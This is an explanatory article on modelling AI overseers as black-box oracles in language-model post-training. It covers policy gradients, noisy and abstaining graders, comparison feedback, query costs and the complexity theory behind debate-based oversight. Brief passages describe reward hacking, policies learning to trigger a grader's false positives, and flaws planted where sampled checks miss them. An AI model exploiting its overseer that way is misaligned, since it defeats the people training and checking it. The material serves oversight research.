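# Modelling overseers whose judgements a training process can query but not inspect

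## How training uses judgements it cannot look inside

Developers train a modern language model in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict text. In the second, called post-training, the model produces answers, an *overseer* judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better-judged answers more likely. An overseer is any source of these judgements, such as a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or a program that checks the answers. The model in training is called the *policy*.

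Most training algorithms receive from the overseer only a score or a choice between two answers, with no information about how the overseer reached that judgement. Some AI safety theorists therefore model the overseer as an *oracle*, a term from the theory of computation for a function that a procedure can query but not inspect.

### One training step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a company that wants a model to draft long contracts as its motivating example. A contract refers to things in the real world, and its meaning depends on human judgement, in the worst case that of a court. Small mistakes matter, and companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. But having people read every draft in full would cost far too much if each reading yielded only one training example.

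The step begins when the training code draws a prompt $x$, here a client's instructions, from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable parameters, produces an answer $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the code samples one. The overseer then returns a score $r(x,y)$, and the algorithm changes $\theta$ slightly. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is simpler than classical reinforcement learning, where a thermostat that switches on the heater changes the room temperature it must respond to next. In the standard language-model setting, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and a single score covers the whole answer.

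The aim of all these steps together is to maximise an objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes as follows:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected score over prompts and the policy's answers to them. The second penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so lowering it lets the policy move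 further from the reference model to reach a higher score.

Developers use the penalty because the score is a stand-in for what they want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes a true reward $R^*$, which the developers care about but cannot access, from a proxy $R$, which they can compute and so use instead. A policy that maximises the proxy hard enough may find answers that score well for bad reasons, and the penalty limits how far it can move towards them by keeping it near the reference model. According to Lambert, the penalty has become less common as developers have moved towards rewards that a program can verify, and many reasoning-focused versions of the training code switch it off.

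In the objective, the policy itself produces the answers $y$ that the overseer has to judge. As training changes the policy, it also changes the *query distribution*, the mix of questions that the overseer faces.

### Why a score is enough

To improve the objective, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the expected score fastest. The score depends on the answer, and the answer depends on $\theta$, so the ordinary chain rule would require the derivative of the overseer's score with respect to the answer, which no human rater can supply.

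A short piece of algebra removes the need for it. For a fixed prompt, and leaving the penalty aside, the expected score is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

For any given answer, the overseer's score does not depend on $\theta$. Only the probability of the answer does, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. That sum runs over far too many answers to compute. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over answers that the policy actually produces:

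$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the best-known algorithm built directly on it. The training code can estimate the average by sampling a few answers. For each answer, it needs $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which it computes from the policy alone, and $r(x,y)$, a single number from the overseer. It doesn't need any derivative of $r$. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, describes the estimator as general-purpose because it uses only the final value of the function being averaged, here $r$. The estimator assumes nothing about the function's internal structure and works equally well with a discrete rule or a black-box physical simulator. The policy, however, must be easy to sample from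 and differentiable in its parameters. The penalty doesn't require the overseer's judgement, since the code can compute it from the probabilities that the two models assign.

In practice the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, which reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Suppose the policy writes four versions of a liability clause and a rater accepts one (score 1) and rejects three (score 0). One common method, REINFORCE Leave One Out, compares each version's score with the average score of the other three. The accepted version gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and each rejected version gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the accepted version and lowers it for those in the rejected versions. If the rater had accepted all four, every difference would be zero and the scores would not change the policy.

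A given score produces the same update whatever the rater's reason for it. One rater may reject a clause because it exposes the client to unlimited damages, and another may reject it because it is long and the workday is nearly over, but the training process receives a 0 in either case.

Training from scores alone produces noisy updates. Lambert explains that in the simpler algorithms, every token in an answer receives the same credit or blame. If a draft of 1,000 clauses scores 0 because of clause 731, the update makes all 1,000 less likely, and the training process needs many more drafts to identify the faulty one. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* describes a general version of this problem. A black-box score typically contains parts unrelated to the parameter being adjusted, and each such part adds variance to the estimate. When the score is a sum of $D$ terms, the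 variance can grow with the square of $D$.

### Who judges, and how much a developer can see

The formula treats every overseer alike, but the overseers themselves are quite different things.

People are the original source of the training signal and the most expensive one, so developers tend to ask them for a limited set of judgements and train a *reward model* on the results. As Lambert describes, developers usually take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher number. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. It then supplied the scores, without human raters, while the policy trained on another 31,000. A third source of the signal is an *automatic grader*, which may compare a mathematical answer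 with the known solution or run code against tests. Some graders are themselves language models that follow written marking instructions.

These overseers also differ in how far a developer can see into them. The lowest level of access is answers only: the training code submits an item and gets back a verdict. With gradient access, the developer can also compute how the score would shift if the answer changed slightly. Full access to the weights goes further still, since the developer can copy the judge, run it as often as computing power allows and read every intermediate value. (Reading the values is a long way from understanding them.)

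Developers can see only the answers that human raters give. A rater can write down reasons, but those are also answers, and they may not match whatever produced the score. A grader that another company hosts behind an interface offers about as little access. A reward model that a developer trained in-house offers the most, because the developer has all its weights.

So the standard loop often uses less information than the developer has. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* describes an alternative, the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the scoring function. This requires a score with usable derivatives and a sampling method that can also be differentiated. In the survey's example with a quadratic function, this estimator was less noisy than the one that uses only scores, though the order could reverse with other functions. The method is harder to apply to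 text because tokens are discrete, but developers can train a policy through a reward model's gradients. A reward model is therefore opaque partly because of the training algorithm, while a human rater is opaque whichever algorithm is used.

### The oracle machine

Turing introduced the mathematical model of answers-only access, the oracle, in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He was studying a class of mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. No mechanical procedure can settle every problem in the class, so he asked the reader to suppose that some unspecified means of solving them was available, "a kind of oracle as it were". He declined to say more about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine".

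Turing then defined the o-machine. An ordinary Turing machine follows a table that gives its next move for every internal state. An o-machine does the same except in a special state, *o*. When it enters *o*, it has a formula marked on its tape, and an oracle sends it to one of two further states depending on whether the formula has a certain property. The table has no entry for *o*, so the machine's description omits how the oracle makes this judgement. Turing still proved that no o-machine can determine, for every o-machine, whether it will go on printing figures forever. His earlier argument about ordinary machines carried over without any further facts about the oracle.

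The modern definition, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues give it, is tidier. An oracle is a function

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^{l} \to \{0,1\}$$

which takes a question written as a string of $l$ bits and returns yes or no. (They also allow answers that vary at random.) An oracle machine $M$ is an ordinary machine with one extra ability: it can write a question $z$ on its tape and receive $\mathcal{O}(z)$ in a single step. The notation $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ means the machine $M$ with its questions answered by $\mathcal{O}$. Swap in a different judge $\mathcal{O}'$ and the instructions $M$ stay the same, while the output of $M^{\mathcal{O}'}$ may differ.

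When Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to language models, $M$ becomes a set of instructions in natural language, and $\mathcal{O}$ stands for human judgement and any other external feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. Turing's oracle was interesting because it could do what no machine can, but "oracle" no longer implies that here. A contract lawyer can fill the role even though the lawyer's judgement may well be a computation like any other. The feature kept from Turing's 1939 definition is the blank in the table, which leaves unspecified how the oracle reaches its answers.

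The word "oracle" also suggests infallibility, and in a sense the oracle is infallible by definition. The right answer to a problem is whatever $M^{\mathcal{O}}$ outputs, so the model has no other standard by which the oracle could be wrong. If the lawyers behind $\mathcal{O}$ all overlook the same kind of flaw, a contract with that flaw can still count as good in the model.

### The contract as an oracle computation

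Suppose the policy has drafted a contract of 1,000 clauses, and the company has written down a procedure for checking it:

1. Split the draft into numbered clauses.
2. Confirm that every defined term has a definition and that every cross-reference points to a clause that exists.
3. Confirm that the instalments add up to the contract price.
4. For each clause, ask whether it gives the client what the instructions call for.
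5. Accept the draft if every check passed, and otherwise reject it.

All 1,000 queries happen in step 4. Everything else is ordinary computation that a short program could do. In symbols, $x$ is the client's instructions, $w$ is the draft, and the draft is good if $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x,w)=1$. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, divides a review of studies on caffeine and learning in much the same way. The oracle judges whether a study has "clear" methodological flaws, but fitting the statistical model afterwards doesn't have to involve the oracle.

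Querying only a sample of clauses would save money, but a random check of 50 clauses out of 1,000 will miss a single planted one 95 per cent of the time. The post illustrates the risk with Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office but gained enormous power by placing a few key phrases in laws he drafted. The legislators who voted for those laws did not notice the phrases.

Human judgement is scarce, so theorists count queries separately from ordinary steps. A computation of $T$ steps could make as many as $T$ queries, and small changes to the procedure can change the count greatly. If step 4 also asked whether each pair of clauses conflicts, it would add 499,500 queries. Replacing the whole procedure with one question, "Is this contract sound?", would reduce the count to one, but a careful answer would still take all the reading that the count was supposed to measure.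 The length $l$ in the definition guards against this by limiting how much a single question can contain. A query count therefore fairly measures the raters' work only when each question is small enough for a rater to judge properly.

The cost of a query also depends on who makes it. As the policy works through the procedure, it can use what it has already learned about human judgement to predict what a lawyer would say about each clause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still write these predictions as queries to $\mathcal{O}$, but nobody has to pay a lawyer for them. The *verifier*, the weaker party that checks the work, sends its queries to human raters, who must be paid. If the verifier's queries stay few while the contracts get longer, human supervision can keep up with the model.

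Whether the number of queries can stay small is a mathematical question about what a checking procedure can guarantee, and with how many queries, when nothing is known about the judge except its answers. Whether those guarantees carry over to real judges depends on how closely the judges resemble $\mathcal{O}$, which is a function fixed in advance whose answer to a question depends only on that question. A lawyer reviewing the nine-hundredth clause of the day may judge it differently than if it had come first. A reward model differs from $\mathcal{O}$ in another way, because its developer can inspect its weights.

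## Choosing the form of the oracle: answers, noise, abstention and cost

Few raters are as consistent as the function $\mathcal{O}$. Two lawyers may disagree about clause 731 of the draft contract, and either may decline to judge it. Theorists have therefore defined several forms of oracle, each with different assumptions about the rater.

| Form of oracle | What it returns for a question $z$ | A lawyer's answer on clause 731 |
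|---|---|---|
| Fixed | one bit, $\mathcal{O}(z)$ | "Reject" |
| Stochastic | a new draw from a distribution $H(z)$ | "Reject", from 8 lawyers in 10 |
| Numerical score | a true value plus random error | "4 out of 10" |
| Comparison | the better of two items | "Worse than the other draft's version" |
| Abstaining | yes, no or "don't know" | "Ask a tax specialist" |
| Priced | any of these, at a cost $c(z)$ | "Reject", with a bill for £40 |

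### Fixed answers

A fixed oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again adds no information. This is a fair description of a program that runs tests on code. It describes people only when a question is so clear that any competent lawyer would give the same answer on any day.

Learning theorists have studied such oracles for decades. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a learner trying to identify an unknown set, which here could be the set of clauses that a client would accept. With a *membership query*, the learner presents one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. The fixed oracle answers queries of this kind. With an *equivalence query*, the learner presents its entire current guess and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample, an item on which the guess is wrong.

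Equivalence queries can be far more powerful than membership queries. Suppose the client objects to exactly one of $N$ possible clauses. A learner with only membership queries may have to ask about $N-1$ of them to find it. With one equivalence query, the learner can propose that the client accepts every clause, and the counterexample will be the one the client objects to.

Human raters cannot normally answer an equivalence query about a reward model, since they would have to check everything the model might score. Random checks are a weaker substitute. A reward model that disagrees with the rater on more than 5 per cent of questions would pass 60 random checks less than 5 per cent of the time. But that guarantee covers only the distribution the checks were drawn from, and training changes the query distribution.

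### Fresh noise and persistent error

A *stochastic oracle* $H$ assigns each question a probability distribution over answers, and each query returns a new draw from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the draws are independent. No checking procedure is then certain to reach the right verdict, so they require the procedure to accept a good contract with probability above two-thirds and a bad one with probability below one-third.

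This form suits a large pool of raters who work separately. If 80 per cent of them would reject clause 731, each query picks one of them at random, and nothing links one answer to the next. Suppose that the majority view counts as correct, so that each answer is wrong with probability 0.2. The company can then ask 11 raters and go with the majority, which is wrong only if at least six of them are:

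$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\; 0.8^{\,11-k} \approx 0.012$$

If raters are this unreliable on every clause, asking once about each of 1,000 clauses produces about 200 wrong answers, and voting reduces that to about 12. With 41 votes per clause, the expected number of wrong answers falls below 0.01, but the company has to pay for 41,000 answers.

*Persistent error* behaves differently. Take a second judge who is wrong on a fixed 5 per cent of questions and gives the same answer however often anyone asks. On a single reading, this judge is four times as accurate as the first. After 11 votes the first judge is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time and the second is still wrong on 5 per cent of questions, or about 50 clauses in the contract. To get past a persistent error, the procedure has to ask something else. Lawyers who all misread a rule about penalty clauses may still answer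 correctly when asked what the client would owe if delivery came a year late. (Some theorists assume only that such errors affect a small fraction of questions, in places nobody knows.)

Real raters fall somewhere between these cases, and adding judges doesn't guarantee independent votes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because they made the same mistakes on the same items.

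Xin's own experiment concerned a single checker judging several answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Averaging dampens the checker's errors if they are independent. Xin generated 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group. The standard formula for the effective size of such a group gives

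$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

so eight answers dampen the errors about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. The errors clustered strongly when the answers contained fractions or square roots, and hardly at all when they contained units. Xin warns that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompts, since a hard prompt can produce errors across its whole group even when the errors are independent once the prompt is given.

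### Graders with constant error rates

An automatic grader can accept a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). The simplest model assumes that each kind of error occurs at random, at a constant rate, FP or FN. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this model.

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let $\tilde r$ be the grader's score. A good answer scores 1 with probability $1-\mathrm{FN}$, and a bad answer scores 1 with probability FP. The expected score is therefore

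$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = (1-\mathrm{FN})\,r^* + \mathrm{FP}\,(1-r^*) = (1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})\,r^* + \mathrm{FP}$$

If the oracle has a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, a policy that is right 30 per cent of the time scores $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.31$ on average. If the policy improves to 60 per cent, it scores 0.52, so its measured progress is 0.7 times its real progress.

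Substituting the expected score into the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = (1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})\, \nabla_\theta J^*(\theta) + \mathrm{FP}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $J^*$ is the expected true reward. The last expectation equals $\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the gradient of a sum of probabilities that is always 1, so it is zero. The noisy gradient therefore points in the same direction as the true one and is shorter by the factor $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$. If FP and FN add up to 1, the grader's scores carry no information and the average gradient vanishes. Beyond that point it reverses, and training favours bad answers.

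The same arithmetic appears in an older result from learning theory. In the *statistical query* model, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner asks for averages, such as how often a rule agrees with the labels, instead of seeing individual labels. It receives each average to within a stated tolerance. Kearns proved that a learner can efficiently learn anything that is efficiently learnable this way from examples whose labels are flipped at random, at any rate $\eta$ below one half. The flips turn a true agreement rate $a$ into $\eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$, and the learner can solve for $a$. The policy gradient is also an average, so random mistakes on individual answers have little effect on its direction.

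Training may still produce a different final policy. The KL penalty described earlier does not pass through the grader, so it stays the same while the reward shrinks. Multiplying the reward by 0.7 has the same effect on the objective as dividing $\beta$ by 0.7, which raises the penalty by about 43 per cent and keeps the final policy closer to the reference model.

Even if the direction is already right, a correction may still help. Cai and colleagues propose two. The first subtracts FP from each score and divides by $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$, so in the example above a score of 1 becomes 1.29 and a score of 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected scores average out to the true reward, but the division also magnifies the noise. The second reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. They apply both corrections after GRPO's normalisation, which they note would otherwise cancel a linear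 adjustment to the scores. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. With real checkers, the second correction beat uncorrected rule-based rewards on each of four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

### Measured effects of imperfect graders

Several experiments have tested how much random error training can tolerate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified version of GRPO and predicted that the sign of $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$ decides whether the policy improves, drifts or gets worse, while its size affects only the speed. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with different amounts of artificial noise. Accuracy rose when this quantity was positive and fell when it was negative.

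Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems, each with three tests. They flipped test results at random while training Qwen3 8B, then measured its performance with the correct tests. When they flipped the results for a prompt's whole group of answers at once, noise of up to 20 per cent lowered the score by less than one percentage point from the 0.890 reached without noise. At 30 per cent the loss was about two points, and from 40 per cent the score dropped substantially. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and at 20 per cent noise the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

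The same experiments suggest that two graders with equal error rates can affect training differently. At 10 per cent noise, flipping whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, whereas flipping each test result separately gave 0.854. According to Plesner and colleagues, whole-group flips are fairly harmless because they exactly reverse the comparisons within a group, so the average update keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $1-2p$, where $p$ is the flip rate. Separate flips distort those comparisons, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the average update is no longer simply rescaled. The difference in scores is only suggestive, since most of these comparisons used only one or two training runs.

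Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time they gave the model a prompt, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. Their result therefore supports the stochastic oracle but has little bearing on a judge who is always wrong about the same things.

Other results fit the formula less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions while training a Qwen model. The model still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 per cent noise, where the formula predicts only slower learning. False negatives and false positives may also have different effects. When Rad and colleagues held the factor at 0.3, training with mostly false negatives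 gave a final score of 16.0 and training with mostly false positives gave 14.6, compared with 20.8 without noise.

The survey reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. By the formula, these graders would shorten the average update to 0.90 and 0.50 of its proper length. Cai and colleagues found that rule-based rewards raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 25.2 to 41.1 per cent, while rewards from a language-model judge raised it only to 29.6. Halving the update should slow learning, and this gap is larger than that might suggest.

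One possible reason is that the judge's error rates varied. In a test where the false-negative rate depended on the answer's format, Cai and colleagues found that uncorrected training lowered a smaller model's score from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, even though $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$ was positive for every format. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random noise mostly delayed training, but false positives that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes made training collapse.

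There is also reason to discount some of the encouraging results. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information, so the formula predicts no improvement on average. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not show these gains, and researchers still dispute the cause. One suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may partly reflect what those models could do before training.

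### Scores and comparisons

A numerical score can convey more than a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) uses an oracle that returns the true value plus a random error. The error has mean zero and is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under some normal distribution. If a rater's scores for one draft have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean-zero condition rules out a rater who gives every long draft an extra point, an error that averaging would not remove.

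Scores also require raters to share a scale, and one lawyer's 7 may be another's 5. A *comparison oracle* avoids this by asking only which of two answers is better. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$ and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and comparisons can reveal scores only up to an additive constant. The model also assumes that raters err because two answers are close in quality, never because one is longer or better formatted.

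Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether learning from comparisons is fundamentally harder than learning from scores. They showed that, under certain conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run on comparisons through an interface that turns them into scores:

1. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and it fixes one reference answer.
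2. When the algorithm requests a score for a new answer, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better the answer is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, the interface asks the rater to compare the new answer with the reference many times, converts the win rate into a score, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

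The number of comparisons that this needs is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, and for linear functions it is roughly the number of features. The error in the scores that the learning algorithm can tolerate is $g$, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into win probabilities. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the comparisons. The number of answers that the algorithm samples does not appear, so a longer training run need not mean more work for the raters.

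The guarantee depends on knowing that curve exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two candidate curves. The true reward must also belong to the set the interface starts with, and the repeated comparisons in step 3 must be independent. A rater with a persistent error would give the same wrong answer every time, and the interface would then produce a wrong score with high confidence.

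Perfectly reliable comparisons also cause trouble, because they show the order of the drafts but not the size of the gaps between them. If raters always prefer draft A to B and B to C, nobody can tell whether a policy that always writes B is better than one that writes A half the time and C half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, how often raters disagree indicates the size of a gap, but large gaps are hard to measure because the better answer wins almost every time. The slope of the win-probability curve is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of 1 increases the bound almost 900-fold, other things being equal.

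People's preferences can also be circular, which no hidden score can reproduce. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the score and look for a *von Neumann winner*, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with certainty, the von Neumann winner picks one of the three at random.

### "Don't know"

An abstaining oracle is useful if the rater tends to abstain where an answer would have been wrong. Xin gives an example using 5,556 mathematical answers that people had labelled. A strict text-matching checker gave a verdict on all of them and was right 75.9 per cent of the time. A numerical checker returned "inapplicable" for forms such as intervals and covered only 30.9 per cent of the answers, but was right on 98.2 per cent of those. As Xin notes, the two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the cases the numerical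 checker covered may have been easier.

The training code must handle each abstention somehow. If it scores "don't know" as 0, a checker that never makes a mistake but abstains on 40 per cent of correct answers has a false-negative rate of 40 per cent. If it discards those answers, the policy learns nothing from them. If it scores each abstention as one half, a policy that usually fails could earn more by writing clauses too obscure for anyone to judge. The remaining option is to pass the question to a better and more expensive rater.

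### A price for each query

With a priced oracle, every query has a cost. In the simplest version every query costs the same, so the total cost can be measured by counting the queries to human raters, as in the contract example. Nishikawa and Suzuki fix the total number of reward observations and ask how close a learner can get to the best possible policy.

They find that it matters which policy the queried answers come from. In their model the reward has many nested parts, and a part becomes visible only after the policy has solved the ones before it, as when a mathematician must find the right theorem before seeing how to apply it. A learner that always queries answers from the original reference model rarely reaches the deeper parts, and when the KL penalty is weak its shortfall can shrink only logarithmically as the budget grows. If the learner instead queries answers from its improving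 policy, the shortfall shrinks much faster, as a power of the budget.

A price per vote also changes when majority voting is worthwhile. Suppose the company can afford 1,100 votes from raters who are independently wrong 20 per cent of the time. Eleven votes are well worth buying to decide whether one clause can go into a signed contract. For training, however, the company could buy 11 votes on each of 100 answers or one vote on each of 1,100. Majority voting raises $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$ from 0.6 to about 0.98, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly with the square of that factor times the number of answers. That product is about 95 with majority voting and 396 with single votes, so single votes are about four times as informative, provided the extra answers are cheap to generate. This calculation does not hold if the raters' errors are persistent, because extra votes then add nothing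 and the extra answers may repeat the same mistake.

Developers can also combine raters that cost different amounts. Cai and colleagues used a cheap rule-based checker for every answer and sent a random sample of its rejections to a small language model to keep a running estimate of the checker's false-negative rate. The policy's predictions of human judgement are cheaper still, but they can be wrong, so a more careful model has separate oracles for the policy and the verifier.

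## Why a proof about an opaque overseer must hold for any oracle

The oracle definitions specify the form of an answer and how errors arise, but not how the judge reaches the answer. A guarantee about checking a model's work therefore has to hold whatever function $\mathcal{O}$ is. Complexity theorists say that a result *relativises* if it stays true when every party can query the same arbitrary oracle. Some of the most powerful known methods for checking an untrusted party's claims do not relativise, which is largely why theorists of AI oversight turned to debate between two models.

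### A test for proof techniques

The idea dates from 1975, when Baker, Gill and Solovay were studying whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku grid, in polynomial time. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them different.

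The oracle that separates P from NP answers yes to at most one of the $2^n$ questions of length $n$, and the problem is to decide whether it answers yes to any of them. Anyone who knows the right question can prove that it does with a single query, but a machine that has to search may need nearly all $2^n$. The oracle that makes P and NP equal is so powerful that a machine with access to it gains nothing from seeing a proposed solution.

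So no relativising proof can settle the question either way, since it would also have to work for the oracle that gives the opposite answer. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, recalls that essentially every technique known at the time relativised. Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, quote John Hopcroft's 1984 remark that nobody had yet solved a problem with two conflicting relativisations, and that researchers generally took this as evidence that such problems were beyond the mathematics of the day. In December 1989, a series of emails announced results about interactive proofs that overcame the barrier these problems posed.

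### What an untrusted prover can establish

In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has only polynomial time, but it can question the prover and toss coins that the prover cannot see. It must accept a true claim with probability above two-thirds when the prover is honest, and a false one with probability below one-third whatever the prover does.

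Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same network with different labels. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier never has to examine all the possible relabellings.

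Two larger classes of problem show how far such methods reach. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding who wins a game with a limited number of moves. In symbols, the question is whether a statement of this kind is true:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall y_0\, \exists x_1\, \forall y_1 \cdots \exists x_n\, \forall y_n\; \varphi(x,y)$$

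In words, there is a first move $x_0$ such that for every reply $y_0$ there is a next move $x_1$, and so on, with the formula $\varphi$ true at the end. The number of possible games grows exponentially, but a machine can play through them one at a time and reuse its memory. NEXP, which is at least as large as PSPACE, contains problems whose solutions, such as a timetable with $2^n$ entries, can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

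Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found the method behind the 1989 announcements, and Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. A single prover can therefore convince a verifier of which player will win a game that the verifier could never explore.

### Turning logic into polynomials

The proof replaces logical operations with arithmetic, a technique called *arithmetisation*. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "$x$ AND $y$" becomes $xy$, "NOT $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ OR $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$. The resulting polynomial agrees with the original formula on zeros and ones, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers.

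Take a contract with three optional clauses: a cap on liability ($x_1$), an insurance requirement ($x_2$) and a right to terminate ($x_3$). A version is acceptable if it has the cap or the insurance, and also the right to terminate. As a polynomial, this rule is

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)\,x_3$$

Three of the eight possible versions are acceptable, but a dishonest prover claims four are. The two parties work modulo 101, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 100. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable that should equal the sum of $g$ over the remaining choices. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then picks a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there.

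| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Random point | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1+x$ | $1+2x$ | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | $5-4x$ | $5+x$ | 7 | 78 | 12 |
| 3 | $78x$ | $12x$ | 3 | 32 | 36 |
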